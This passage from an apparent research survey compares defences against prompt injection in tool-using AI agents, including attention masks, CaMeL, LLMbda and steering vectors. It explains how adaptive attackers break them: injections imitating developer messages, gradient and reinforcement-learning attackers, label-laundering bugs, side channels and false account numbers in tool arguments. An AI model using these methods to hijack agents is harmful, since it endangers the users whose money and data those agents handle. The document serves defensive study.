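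A developer could apply the mask only some of the time. For example, the model might choose `send_payment` with the mask on, then fill in the account number with it off. The email could then affect the account number but not the choice of tool. To keep later choices of tool independent of the email, the mask would have to hide the account number's tokens as well as the email. This amounts to the dual-model pattern inside a single model, and the email could still supply a false account number, as it could in that pattern.

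Separate modules can provide a similar guarantee for training data. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a separate module on each restricted set of documents. When someone uses the model, the software switches on only modules trained on data that person may access. It must also choose among the permitted modules without using restricted data, because the choice could reveal something about that data. The model's structure enforces this separation, but the guarantee covers only what the model learned in training, not injections in its prompt.

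### Contextual Integrity Verification

Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposes Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), a mask with several levels of trust. In Gupta's examples, the developer's text has trust level 100, the user's has 80 and web content has 20. The software signs each token together with its level and position, using HMAC, as macaroons do. Gupta's main theorem is that a less trusted token cannot affect the final hidden state of a more trusted one. The proof is also by induction over layers.

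The mask printed in the paper does not support this theorem. When token $i$ attends to token $j$, the software adds this value to the attention score:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T_i \ge T_j \\ -\infty & \text{if } T_i < T_j \end{cases}$$

Here $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the trust levels of the two tokens. The formula prevents less trusted tokens from attending to more trusted ones. This protects secrecy, since it stops a web page's tokens from absorbing the developer's confidential instructions. The theorem concerns integrity, which requires the opposite rule, that more trusted tokens may not attend to less trusted ones. The proof relies on the mask blocking this, but the printed formula allows it. The paper gives the rule twice, the same way both times, so this is probably more than a single typo.

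Reversing the inequality would repair the theorem but not solve the problem for agents. CIV gives each generated token the lowest trust level in its history. Suppose the plumber's email has level 20. The assistant's response then has level 20 as well, unless the developer changes this rule:

| Mask | Level of the response | Can it read the user's request? | Can it read the email? |
|---|---|---|---|
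| As printed | 20 | No | Yes |
| Reversed | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Reversed | 80 | Yes | No |

The mask as printed would let the assistant read the attacker's text but not the user's request. If the mask is reversed and the response is at level 20, the theorem does not protect the tool call, because the response is no more trusted than the email. Raising the response to level 80 protects the tool call but prevents the assistant from reading the bill.

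The signatures do not change this. They can show that nobody altered a token's trust level after the software assigned it, but the mask determines what effect that level has.

Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded with CIV, compared with about half without it. The tests did not include agents with tools. Given the formula, the code may work differently from the description. Gupta also reports replacing "20 decoder layers" of Llama 3 8B, which has 32. If the other 12 kept ordinary attention, untrusted text could influence trusted tokens through them. Anyone relying on CIV's guarantee would need to check the published code.

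### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL doesn't change attention and instead restricts the program that calls the tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues define its guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that every run follows a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. The second is that every tool call satisfies the security policies. If $P(r)$ is the set of tool sequences that the program for request $r$ allows, control-flow integrity requires

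$$C(r, e) \in P(r) \quad \text{for every email } e.$$

Noninterference would require the same sequence for every email. CaMeL guarantees this only if the program has a single path. If the program pays bills and ignores receipts, $P(r)$ contains two sequences, and the email can determine which one runs.

The guarantee is weak if the program allows too much. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools, so text in the file could determine which tool the program called. With the policies off, two injections succeeded this way without departing from the program.

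The guarantee also depends on several trusted parts:

| Trusted part | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The user pastes in an attacker's text, and the planner treats it as part of the request |
| Tool descriptions | An attacker edits a description, which the planner reads before writing the program |
| Source labels | The harness marks an outsider's text as trusted |
| The interpreter | A bug removes a label from an untrusted value |
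| The policies | A missing rule allows a harmful call |
| The tools | `send_payment` does something other than make the requested payment |

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, regard the first assumption as a serious gap for companies, because phishing can persuade employees to enter an attacker's prompt. They suggest screening the user's request too, although a filter would not provide a guarantee. The assumption about labels is also a matter of choice, since CaMeL's threat model trusts the output of some tools and not others, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out.

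Bugs in the interpreter can make a security policy ineffective in practice. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into longer text, the value can become trusted. A policy that checks where a payment's recipient came from won't work if the interpreter has already lost that information.

The successful attack on three linked CaMeL agents is an example of a general problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a system in which one agent calls another as a tool can lack control-flow integrity even if every agent has it on its own. They assume that a user can ask any agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. Under that assumption, if any tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence another agent's plan. Multi-CaMeL's separate channels are meant to prevent this.

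### Side channels

Information can also leak through side channels, such as how often a program does something or how long it takes. Suppose an assistant opens the plumber's website once for each unpaid bill. Each visit sends only public information, but anyone who reads the site's log can work out how many unpaid bills the user has. Tallam and Miller describe such leaks through loops, error messages and timing. They suggest preventing them by limiting the number of repetitions, returning errors in the same form as ordinary results and making sensitive operations take a fixed time.

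Garby and colleagues found a less obvious leak in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program starts with two public values, `low` and `rich`, both set to true. If the user's secret bank balance is above 1,000 euros, the program sets `low` to false. Then, if `low` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. CaMeL updates a label only when the program actually changes the value:

| | Balance above 1,000 euros | Balance of 1,000 euros or less |
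|---|---|---|
| `low` | False, secret | True, public |
| `rich` | True, public | False, public |

In both cases `rich` reveals whether the balance is above 1,000 euros, but it is labelled as readable by anyone. A policy would therefore let the program send it to an outsider. The email cannot add such code to the program, but the privileged model might write something similar by accident. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter, so it has the same flaw.

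CaMeL can also leak information through its response to errors. Whether a policy blocks a run may depend on a secret, and if the run fails, software outside the interpreter can start another. Each run's success or failure reveals at most one bit, but 20 such outcomes can distinguish 2²⁰ values, or about a million.

These side channels mainly threaten secrecy. They don't let the email add a call to `forward_email`. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that several permitted information flows may together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

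### A harness with a machine-checked proof

Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no proof that its label tracking is correct. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed agent loop. To cover more kinds of agents, they created LLMbda, a small programming language with a noninterference theorem that covers every program written in it, including those a model writes while the agent is running. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The interpreter they proved theorems about is also the one that runs and calls the model, rather than a separate, unverified version.

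Their theorem ignores differences in whether a program finishes. Suppose that with one email the assistant pays with probability 0.6, asks the user with probability 0.2 and otherwise never finishes. With another email, the probabilities of paying and asking are 0.5 and 0.3. The theorem allows this difference because the larger probability for each outcome, 0.6 for paying and 0.3 for asking, adds up to no more than 1. If the assistant always either paid or asked, and paid with probability 0.6 for one email and 0.5 for the other, the larger probabilities would be 0.6 for paying and 0.5 for asking. These add up to 1.1, which the theorem forbids. For programs that always finish, the theorem therefore requires each outcome to have the same probability with either email.

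If payments required trusted values, an assistant under this rule could not use an account number from an email. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` command, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. The command weakens the integrity guarantee, but Garby and colleagues prove that it cannot be used to leak secrets. Each use appears explicitly in the program, so a reviewer can find every exception. In tests on AgentDojo's bank, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both times because the agent endorsed payment details from a file that the attacker had replaced.

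Even with the proof, developers have to label data sources correctly and put the right checks in each tool. The proof also treats the tools and their data as part of the program, so it does not cover the connection to a real bank or email server.

### Tests, code review and proof

Learned defences such as steering vectors and trained gates have no proofs of this kind, so developers have to rely on tests, most commonly with attacks that were not used in training. In one such test, CounterSteer stopped all 52 tool hijacks. If the attacks were independent and each had the same chance $p$ of success, the probability of seeing no successes would be $(1 - p)^{52}$. This is above 5 per cent for any $p$ up to about 5.6 per cent, so the test does not rule out a failure rate of one in 20. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent attacks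 without a success.

Testing a probabilistic separation would only establish its failure rate for attacks like the ones tested. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an attacker can use an optimiser to search for the cases where such a separation fails. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a defence, imitates this search. It can prove that a defence can fail, but finding no successful attack may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

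Causal tests can show that a vector affects whether the model obeys, as Russinovich's did for CounterSteer, but they do not rule out other ways an injection could influence the model.

Benchmarks can also mislead readers about software defences. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 banking cases, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Writing the plan in advance defeats these attacks without any labels or policies, so only the other 47 cases test the labels and policies. By their calculation, a defence that succeeds in all 47 could still have a true resistance rate of only 92.4 per cent.

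Software defences have the advantage that a reviewer can read the rules. If `send_payment` accepts only recipients from the user's request, the reviewer doesn't need to test different emails to know what the rule forbids. Reviewers can still miss mistakes, as the flaw in CaMeL's labels shows. But once a developer fixes such a flaw, the fix holds for every wording of an email, whereas a model retrained on a successful attack may still be vulnerable to close variants.

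CaMeLoT's model checker automates part of this review. It treats each loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe program but should not miss a violation that appears only after many repetitions. Its result is reliable only if the program was translated accurately and the data labeled correctly. A machine-checked proof can rule out some of these errors, but only in the parts of the system it describes.

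### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is more about whether a boundary follows a fixed rule or learned behaviour than about whether it lies inside or outside the model. For example, a hard mask operates inside the model, and its guarantee has a simple proof. The classifier in Claude Code's Auto Mode operates outside the model that does the work, but Anthropic does not claim that it guarantees security.

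A learned defence could match the guarantees of fixed rules if someone proved a limit on how much any email can affect the agent's choice of tools. For the tool hijack, the limit might be

$$\left| \Pr(\texttt{forward\_email} \mid r, e) - \Pr(\texttt{forward\_email} \mid r, e') \right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every pair of emails $e$ and $e'$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The proof would have to apply to a model that can still read the bill. It would also need a very small $\varepsilon$, because attackers can try repeatedly. None of the learned defences described so far has a proof like this.

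To show that such defences can never work, researchers would need a stronger theorem than the one by Pant and colleagues. They would have to prove that, for any model that can read the bill and use the tools, some email makes the model take a forbidden action. They could not assume that trusted and untrusted hidden states overlap, or treat a lack of proof as evidence of failure.

LLMbda shows that a proof is possible for software defences. We don't yet know whether the proof's assumptions hold in a working agent with real tools and policies written by ordinary developers. Reviewers could find out for a particular agent by checking every route to its tools and every place where it turns untrusted data into trusted data.

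## Results against attackers who adapt

No learned defence has a proof that covers every email, so the case for such defences depends on what happens when someone tries hard to break them. Fixed benchmarks don't measure this. Let $s(e)$ be the probability that an injection $e$ achieves the attacker's goal. A benchmark with a list $A$ of injections measures the average over the list, while an adaptive attacker looks for the highest value anywhere:

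$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{e \in A} s(e) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \max_{e}\, s(e).$$

Suppose 99 wordings of an order to forward the mailbox never work and one works 90 per cent of the time. The benchmark reports a success rate of 0.9 per cent, averaged over all 100, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed 90 per cent of the time.

### Twelve defences broken

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) set the standard for adaptive tests. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Smaller tests had already found similar weaknesses. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), a language model that screened for injections stopped all 16 fixed attacks on an agent but missed five of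 16 optimised ones.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

- a gradient search, which needs the model's weights
- reinforcement learning, which trains a second model to write injections
- a search in which a language model keeps rewriting the most successful injections
- a public competition with more than 500 human participants.

They chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and set no tight limit on computing power.

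On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and against sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The rewriting search raised the attack success rate above 95 per cent for both. Trained defences did no better. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2 to 96 per cent, and the trained attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case. Many of the successful injections imitated messages from the developer, which fits the evidence that models use style to identify who is speaking.

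The search also beat detectors that screen text for injections, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent again on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The search beat it 76 per cent of the time without using any knowledge of how it works and 95 per cent of the time with that knowledge. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

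These results show that the defences can be broken, but they don't measure how much effort it takes. The rates also come from different models and benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using them to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences used a design like CaMeL or edited hidden states while an agent was running. The closest was Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to change its hidden states and prevent jailbreaks, and the trained attacker beat it every time.

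The paper does suggest one way to improve trained defences, which is to optimise new attacks during training. In image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks also failed, and only this method produced meaningful robustness, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. SecPO uses this approach when it searches for strong injections.

### CounterSteer against AutoDojo

Human competitions are expensive and hard to repeat. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic attacker that anyone can rerun against a new defence. It starts with injections from existing attacks and counts how many user tasks each one hijacks. A language model then uses the scores to generate a possible explanation of why some injections did better, and writes a new one. The software tries the new injection on the defended agent and adds the result to the earlier ones. It runs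 this cycle six times for each attacker goal. The only feedback is the number of successes, and the attacker has no information about which defence is running or what the user has asked for.

Russinovich ran this attacker against CounterSteer, which steers the hidden states of tool results, and against nine rivals. The rates are averages over 36 combinations of setting, attacker goal and place for the injection. The last column gives benign utility as a share of the undefended model's:

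| Defence | Attack success, GPT-OSS-20B | Attack success, Qwen3-30B | Benign utility kept, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% | 100% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 41.1% | 78.0% |
| ProtectAI detector | 14.6% | not tested | 47.2% |
| SecAlign | 16.0% | not tested | 90.4% |
| PIGuard detector | 16.6% | 36.0% | 58.2% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% | 90.6% |
| CachePrune | 30.5% | 55.8% | 88.7% |
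| Repeated reminder | 47.3% | not tested | 88.7% |
| Sandwiching | 48.9% | not tested | 88.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 detector | 52.7% | 67.0% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 58.5% | not tested | 92.5% |

CounterSteer removed about three quarters of the successful attacks on both models. On GPT-OSS-20B, only SecAlign did as well without a much larger loss of utility. CounterSteer was less effective on Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered the attack success rate only from 37.7 to 30.7 per cent, while CachePrune lowered it to 25.2. The other two models in Russinovich's study were not tested against adaptive attackers.

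Rewriting the injections helped the attacker little against CounterSteer. On GPT-OSS-20B, the starting injections succeeded 14.7 per cent of the time, and six rounds of rewriting added 2.8 percentage points. The remaining successes were concentrated in the banking tasks, at 45.8 per cent. The best attack there was a false entry on a bill, so CounterSteer had no instruction to suppress.

A different search tried 24 wordings of each injection. It found a working tool hijack in 3 of 18 cases but succeeded much more often when it targeted the arguments of a legitimate call.

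Russinovich also gave an attacker the model's weights and the exact steering vector. The attacker used a gradient search to add text to each of 52 tool hijacks, and two succeeded. The search may have been a poor one, which weakens this result as evidence for the defense. On the undefended model, the same injections worked in 22 cases with the added text and in 26 without it.

Russinovich also tested whether an attacker could weaken the edit by writing text that lengthens the model's hidden states. CounterSteer subtracts a vector of fixed size, so it turns a long hidden state less than a short one. In the earlier two-number example, subtracting 4 from the instruction part of (3, 4) removed it completely. If the attacker could double the state to (6, 8), the same subtraction would leave (6, 4), which keeps half of the instruction part. Lengthening the states by a quarter would be enough to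 raise argument manipulation from 9.6 to 59.6 per cent. Russinovich tried 14 ways of writing such text, and the best lengthened the instruction's states by only 0.6 per cent. Text optimised to have little of the steering direction in it remains untested.

### Replaying attacks from a competition

No attack succeeded against CounterSteer in 2,052 episodes. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. Participants submitted 461,640 attacks against assistants protected by spotlighting, detectors or both. Russinovich replayed the 2,018 different texts that had fully succeeded, some more than once because they had beaten several levels of the competition. On Qwen3-30B, 117 of 1,537 replayed attacks worked without CounterSteer and none worked with it.

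These attackers were skilled, but they had never seen CounterSteer or either model. Attacks often fail to transfer between models. When a team sent the same text to both competition models, an attack that worked on one worked on the other only 14.3 per cent of the time. The replayed prompts also contained the competition's warnings about injections. In a sample of 256 cases, removing them raised attack success on the undefended GPT-OSS-20B from 7.0 to 25.4 per cent.

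At least 90 per cent of the attacks that worked on the undefended models imitated conversation turns or tool calls. CounterSteer's vector is meant to stop models from mistaking such imitations for real ones. The zero success rate is good evidence that it does so for wordings its designer did not choose, but a replay cannot show how well the defence would work if the participants could respond to it.

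### Attackers trained against Heads of Security

A stronger black-box method, RL-Hammer, trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning. Shilov and colleagues trained separate attackers against GPT-OSS-20B, two defended versions of it and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They then tested each attacker on goals from InjecAgent that it had not trained on:

| Attacker trained against | Success on undefended GPT-OSS-20B | Success on SecAlign | Success on Heads of Security |
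|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Heads of Security | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% |

The highest attack success rates are 97 per cent without a defence, 85 per cent with SecAlign and 10 per cent with the attention gates of Heads of Security (HoS). On Llama-3.3-70B they are 99, 82 and 1 per cent. Fixed InjecAgent attacks never succeeded against any of the GPT-OSS versions, so testing with them alone would not have shown the difference.

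The attacker trained against SecAlign did better against HoS than the attacker trained against HoS itself. Reinforcement learning improves an attacker by rewarding its successes, but the HoS-trained attacker succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts, compared with 80.2 per cent for the SecAlign-trained one. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the HoS-trained attacker had too few successes to learn from. A better training method might start with an easier target and work up to HoS, so an attacker could possibly exceed the 10 per cent that was the best rate these attackers achieved.

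An attacker who has the model's weights can also use gradients to learn from failures. The researchers took Claudini, a leading white-box attack, and had a language model improve it against HoS over 50 rounds. They measured the computation needed to succeed in half of 100 cases. On AgentDojo, the attack needed about $6 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per case with HoS, and 2.2 to $2.3 \times 10^{16}$ with SecAlign or no defence. On InjecAgent, it needed $3 \times 10^{16}$ with HoS and less than $10^{16}$ without it.

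Tripling the computation an attack needs is a real improvement, whereas SecAlign offered almost none. But a processor that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second can do $6 \times 10^{16}$ in a minute at full speed. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if a day on rented hardware can break it. HoS fails that test against an attacker who has the weights.

### Semantic Overlays with the weights exposed

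Adding trained edits to marked text gave near-perfect results against fixed attacks. When Penman gave a gradient search access to the weights, the search succeeded on 72 per cent of 50 AlpacaFarm items. After 300 steps of adversarial training, which changed only the adapters, the rate fell to 14 per cent. With only 50 items, the true rate after training could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 per cent.

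Black-box attackers did less well. On PIArena, a model that rewrote each injection succeeded on 10.8 per cent of items, compared with 97 per cent without the adapters. An AI agent that knew about the defence made 222 attempts against an earlier version, and none of its direct claims to authority worked.

The fall in the attack success rate from 72 to 14 per cent supports the advice to train on optimised attacks. But the next attacker can optimise against the newly trained model, and the method doesn't guarantee that the rate will ever reach zero.

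### CaMeL, Progent and other external defences

Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo against ten defences outside the model's internal computation. Two of them are new here. DRIFT has a language model plan the agent's tool calls and check any departure from the plan. ROPE traces where each sensitive argument came from and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases:

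| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard detector | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new injection. A real attacker would use whichever of the two injections worked better.

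Adapting helped attackers most against defences that use a learned model to decide what to block, such as PIGuard, DataFilter and DRIFT. Attack success rates against ROPE and CaMeL, which check where values came from, either fell or barely changed. Across the five agents tested, AutoDojo's success rate against CaMeL was between 0.0 and 1.8 per cent, almost the same as the fixed attack's, and every success was in the travel tasks.

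On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more to outside content. The success rate was 54.2 per cent when the request left the action itself to that content, as in "do the tasks on my list", 31.1 per cent when it left only details such as an account number, and 17.3 per cent when it specified everything. The 54.2 per cent figure comes from only 24 cases. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE did not show this pattern, because they often permitted only reading for requests that left something open, or refused values that did not come from the user.

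In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent separately with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to beat it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. That adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that did worse than the fixed ones, so the result is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. The researchers call it one small data point.

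Confidence in external defences rests mostly on fixed benchmarks, which proved unreliable for spotlighting and SecAlign. For example, neither Narisetty and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on FIDES.

### What a zero means for a fixed rule

A test in which no attack succeeds supports different conclusions about CaMeL and a learned edit. The learned edit has a low $s(e)$ for the injections tested, but an attacker can search for an injection with a higher $s(e)$.

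In CaMeL, no email can add a call to `forward_email` to the program, so for this attack

$$s(e) = 0 \quad \text{for every email } e.$$

An attacker who tries different wordings will not find one that works, provided the labels, interpreter and policies are correct. The zero in the test was therefore expected from the design, and the test mainly checks that the software follows that design.

AutoDojo is poorly suited to finding mistakes in those parts, because it varies only the text of an injection. It doesn't edit tool descriptions or look for side channels, and it would not find the label bugs that Garby and colleagues discovered by studying how the interpreter handles programs. Narisetty and colleagues point out that fooling a detector is no longer enough here, since the attacker has to cause harm through actions that the policy allows.

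An attack can succeed without any bug. Foerster and colleagues found this with branch steering, in which the attacker influences which part of the program runs. A "pixel attack" got past even their strictest check, which they had set to favour security even though this caused many false alarms.

Testers could examine CaMeL more strictly by letting the attacker choose every answer from the quarantined model and every untrusted tool result, then checking whether a harmful call goes through. They wouldn't need to search for injections, because no email could give the attacker more control than this. A learned defence has no equivalent test, because an attacker who could choose the model's output would already have succeeded.

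CaMeL's zero attack success rate should also be considered together with its low benign utility. On AgentDyn, where CaMeL would need many new policies, an earlier study reported that attack success and benign utility were both zero for every model tested.

### Comparing the results

The table brings together the main adaptive results. Rates in brackets are for the same model without the defence:

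| Defence | Attacker's access | Budget | Benchmark and model | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Repeated queries | No fixed limit | AgentDojo | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Repeated queries | No fixed limit | AgentDojo | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| SecAlign | Success counts | Six rewrites per goal | AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% (67.3%) | Russinovich |
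| CounterSteer | Success counts | Six rewrites per goal | AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% (67.3%) | Russinovich |
| CounterSteer | Weights and steering vector | 500 search steps per case | Russinovich's tool hijacks, GPT-OSS-20B | 3.8% (42.3%) | Russinovich |
| SecAlign | Repeated queries | Training an attacking model | InjecAgent, GPT-OSS-20B | 85% (97%) | Shilov and colleagues |
| Heads of Security | Repeated queries | Training an attacking model | InjecAgent, GPT-OSS-20B | 10% (97%) | Shilov and colleagues |
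| Heads of Security | Weights | About 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per case | AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B | 50% (same rate at about 2.3 × 10¹⁶) | Shilov and colleagues |
| Semantic Overlays | No weights | Rewriting by a second model | PIArena, Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% (97%) | Penman |
| Semantic Overlays | Weights | Gradient search on 50 items | AlpacaFarm, Qwen3.5-9B | 72%, or 14% after adversarial training | Penman |
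| Progent | Success counts | Six rewrites per goal | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% (52.4%) | Ma and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Success counts | Six rewrites per goal | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% (52.4%) | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent | Knowledge of the design | One handwritten attack | AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6% (25.8% with fixed attacks) | Narisetty and colleagues |

Only a few of these rows can be compared directly. SecAlign and CounterSteer were tested against the same AutoDojo attacker on the same model, SecAlign and HoS were tested against the same trained attackers, and Progent and CaMeL were tested against the same AutoDojo attacker on GPT-4o-mini.

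CounterSteer's 17.5 per cent and CaMeL's zero both come from AutoDojo, but they aren't directly comparable because the agents and scoring were different. Russinovich counted the best injection, including the ones the attacker started with, while Ma and colleagues counted only new ones. The AlpacaFarm figures are even less comparable with the rest, because making a model print a phrase is different from making an agent move money. The white-box rates also can't be ranked fairly against the black-box ones.

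The failure rate of the detector PIGuard varied widely with the setting. It failed 71 per cent of the time against the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, 28.0 per cent against AutoDojo on GPT-4o-mini, and 0.8 per cent against AutoDojo on Claude Haiku 4.5. The last figure is weak evidence of PIGuard's effectiveness, because AutoDojo succeeded only 1.8 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

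SecAlign's results suggest that CounterSteer may be vulnerable to stronger attackers. On GPT-OSS-20B, 16.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against SecAlign when the attacker had six rewrites, and 85 per cent succeeded when the attacker was trained. The benchmarks and training details differed, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. CounterSteer matched SecAlign against the weaker attacker, but nobody has reported testing it against the stronger one.

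Each success rate also depends on the attacker's effort, and rises with it. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's rate was 26.0 per cent after two rounds and 30.8 per cent after 12. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

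### An experiment with both families

None of these studies tests both an edit to the hidden states and a design like CaMeL against the same attacker. The experiment is feasible, but it needs an open-weight agent capable enough to write CaMeL's programs, possibly Llama-3.3-70B or a newer model. Researchers would run the same tasks with CounterSteer, HoS, Semantic Overlays and SecPO, then with CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. They would also run the tasks with no defence and with one defence from each family combined.

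Every defence would face the same attackers with the same number of attempts: AutoDojo run for far more than six rounds, an RL-Hammer attacker trained in stages, and human experts who know how the defence works. A separate test would give attackers the weights, the source code and the policies. The results should show curves of attack success against effort, with tool hijacks, argument manipulation and delegated authority counted separately. They should also include benign utility.

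If CaMeL works as designed, the success rate of tool hijacks should stay at zero however long the attacker tries, apart from bugs that developers can fix. If success rates against the learned defences climb towards the undefended rate, developers would have strong reason to put the boundary in software wherever they can plan the task in advance. But if the rate against one of them barely rises even at a high attack budget, and the agent completes many more tasks than it does under CaMeL, that defence's lack of a proof would matter much less in practice.

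## Attacks that supply false data instead of instructions

If the plumber's bill has the attacker's account number on it, the bill contains no instruction for the model to ignore, and fixing the sequence of tool calls in advance does not help either.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this prompt injection. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) reserves that term for planted instructions and classes false values in tool calls as misinformation. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) treats any argument manipulation as a form of indirect injection. The distinction matters for interpreting the experiments because many tests of argument manipulation plant an instruction to use new details, not just a false number.

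### Where the model decides to comply

Russinovich divides attacks by where the decision to comply is made:

| Attack | Where the decision lies | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack | In the retrieved text, as the model processes it | Steering the hidden states of that text |
| Argument manipulation | In the model's own reasoning, as it writes the argument | Fine-tuning, as in SecAlign |
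| Delegated authority | In the user's request | Provenance checks outside the model, such as ROPE |

The first two remedies come from tests on GPT-OSS-20B and other open models. The third relies on other people's work because those tests did not include the ROPE defence.

The evidence for the second row comes from linear probes trained to predict whether an argument manipulation would succeed. When the comparison was limited to attacks with similar wording, probes on the injected text scored 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probes on the end of the prompt did no better. Probes at the point where the model writes the argument scored between 0.824 and 0.903. In all 306 successful manipulations that Russinovich examined, the model also reasoned before making the call, and it typically wrote the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its response.

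The probe results are less conclusive than they look. A probe that reads the hidden states while the model writes the attacker's account number may just be detecting the number. The score of 0.824 is better evidence because it comes from the point where the model chooses the value. Linear probes failed on the email, but a different kind of classifier might still find the information there.

Steering at the point where the decision became readable did not help much. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases when CounterSteer also edited every token the model wrote, compared with 5 of 65 when it edited only the tool results.

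An adaptive search showed how much of the problem remained. For each of 18 cases, it tried 24 wordings that varied in tone and in how much authority they claimed:

| Defence on GPT-OSS-20B | Cases broken | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

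Some of the most effective wordings against CounterSteer were bland and presented the new value as a routine correction. This fits with Russinovich having built the steering vector from examples that mostly claimed authority. CounterSteer reduced the success of attacks that claimed authority by 65 to 79 per cent, but reduced the success of a bare instruction by only 34 per cent. The count of 13 also includes attacks that only partly delivered the attacker's text. When the exact text had to reach the tool, the search succeeded in one case with CounterSteer and three without a defence.

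SecAlign's result also needs a caveat, because its training had covered the same range of wordings. It did no better than CounterSteer on AutoDojo's banking tasks. Attacks there succeeded 47 per cent of the time, and the most effective one was a false entry on a bill. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to reject planted corrections, but a false entry doesn't contain one.

### Why a fixed plan leaves the gap

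CaMeL's fixed program keeps the plumber's email from adding a tool call, but the account number still comes from the email, and only CaMeL's policies can block a false one. Russinovich reports that CaMeL's designers call protection against this attack a "stated non-goal" of isolating the control flow.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the policies help. They adapted 144 cases from AgentDojo so that the attack leaves the requested tool in place and changes one of its arguments. Some of their results were:

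| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success, GPT-4o | Benign utility, Qwen3.6-27B | Benign utility, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 57.6% | 90.3% | 81.9% |
| Spotlighting | 69.4% | 59.7% | 92.4% | 84.7% |
| MELON | 79.2% | 43.1% | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 37.5% | 86.1% | 79.9% |
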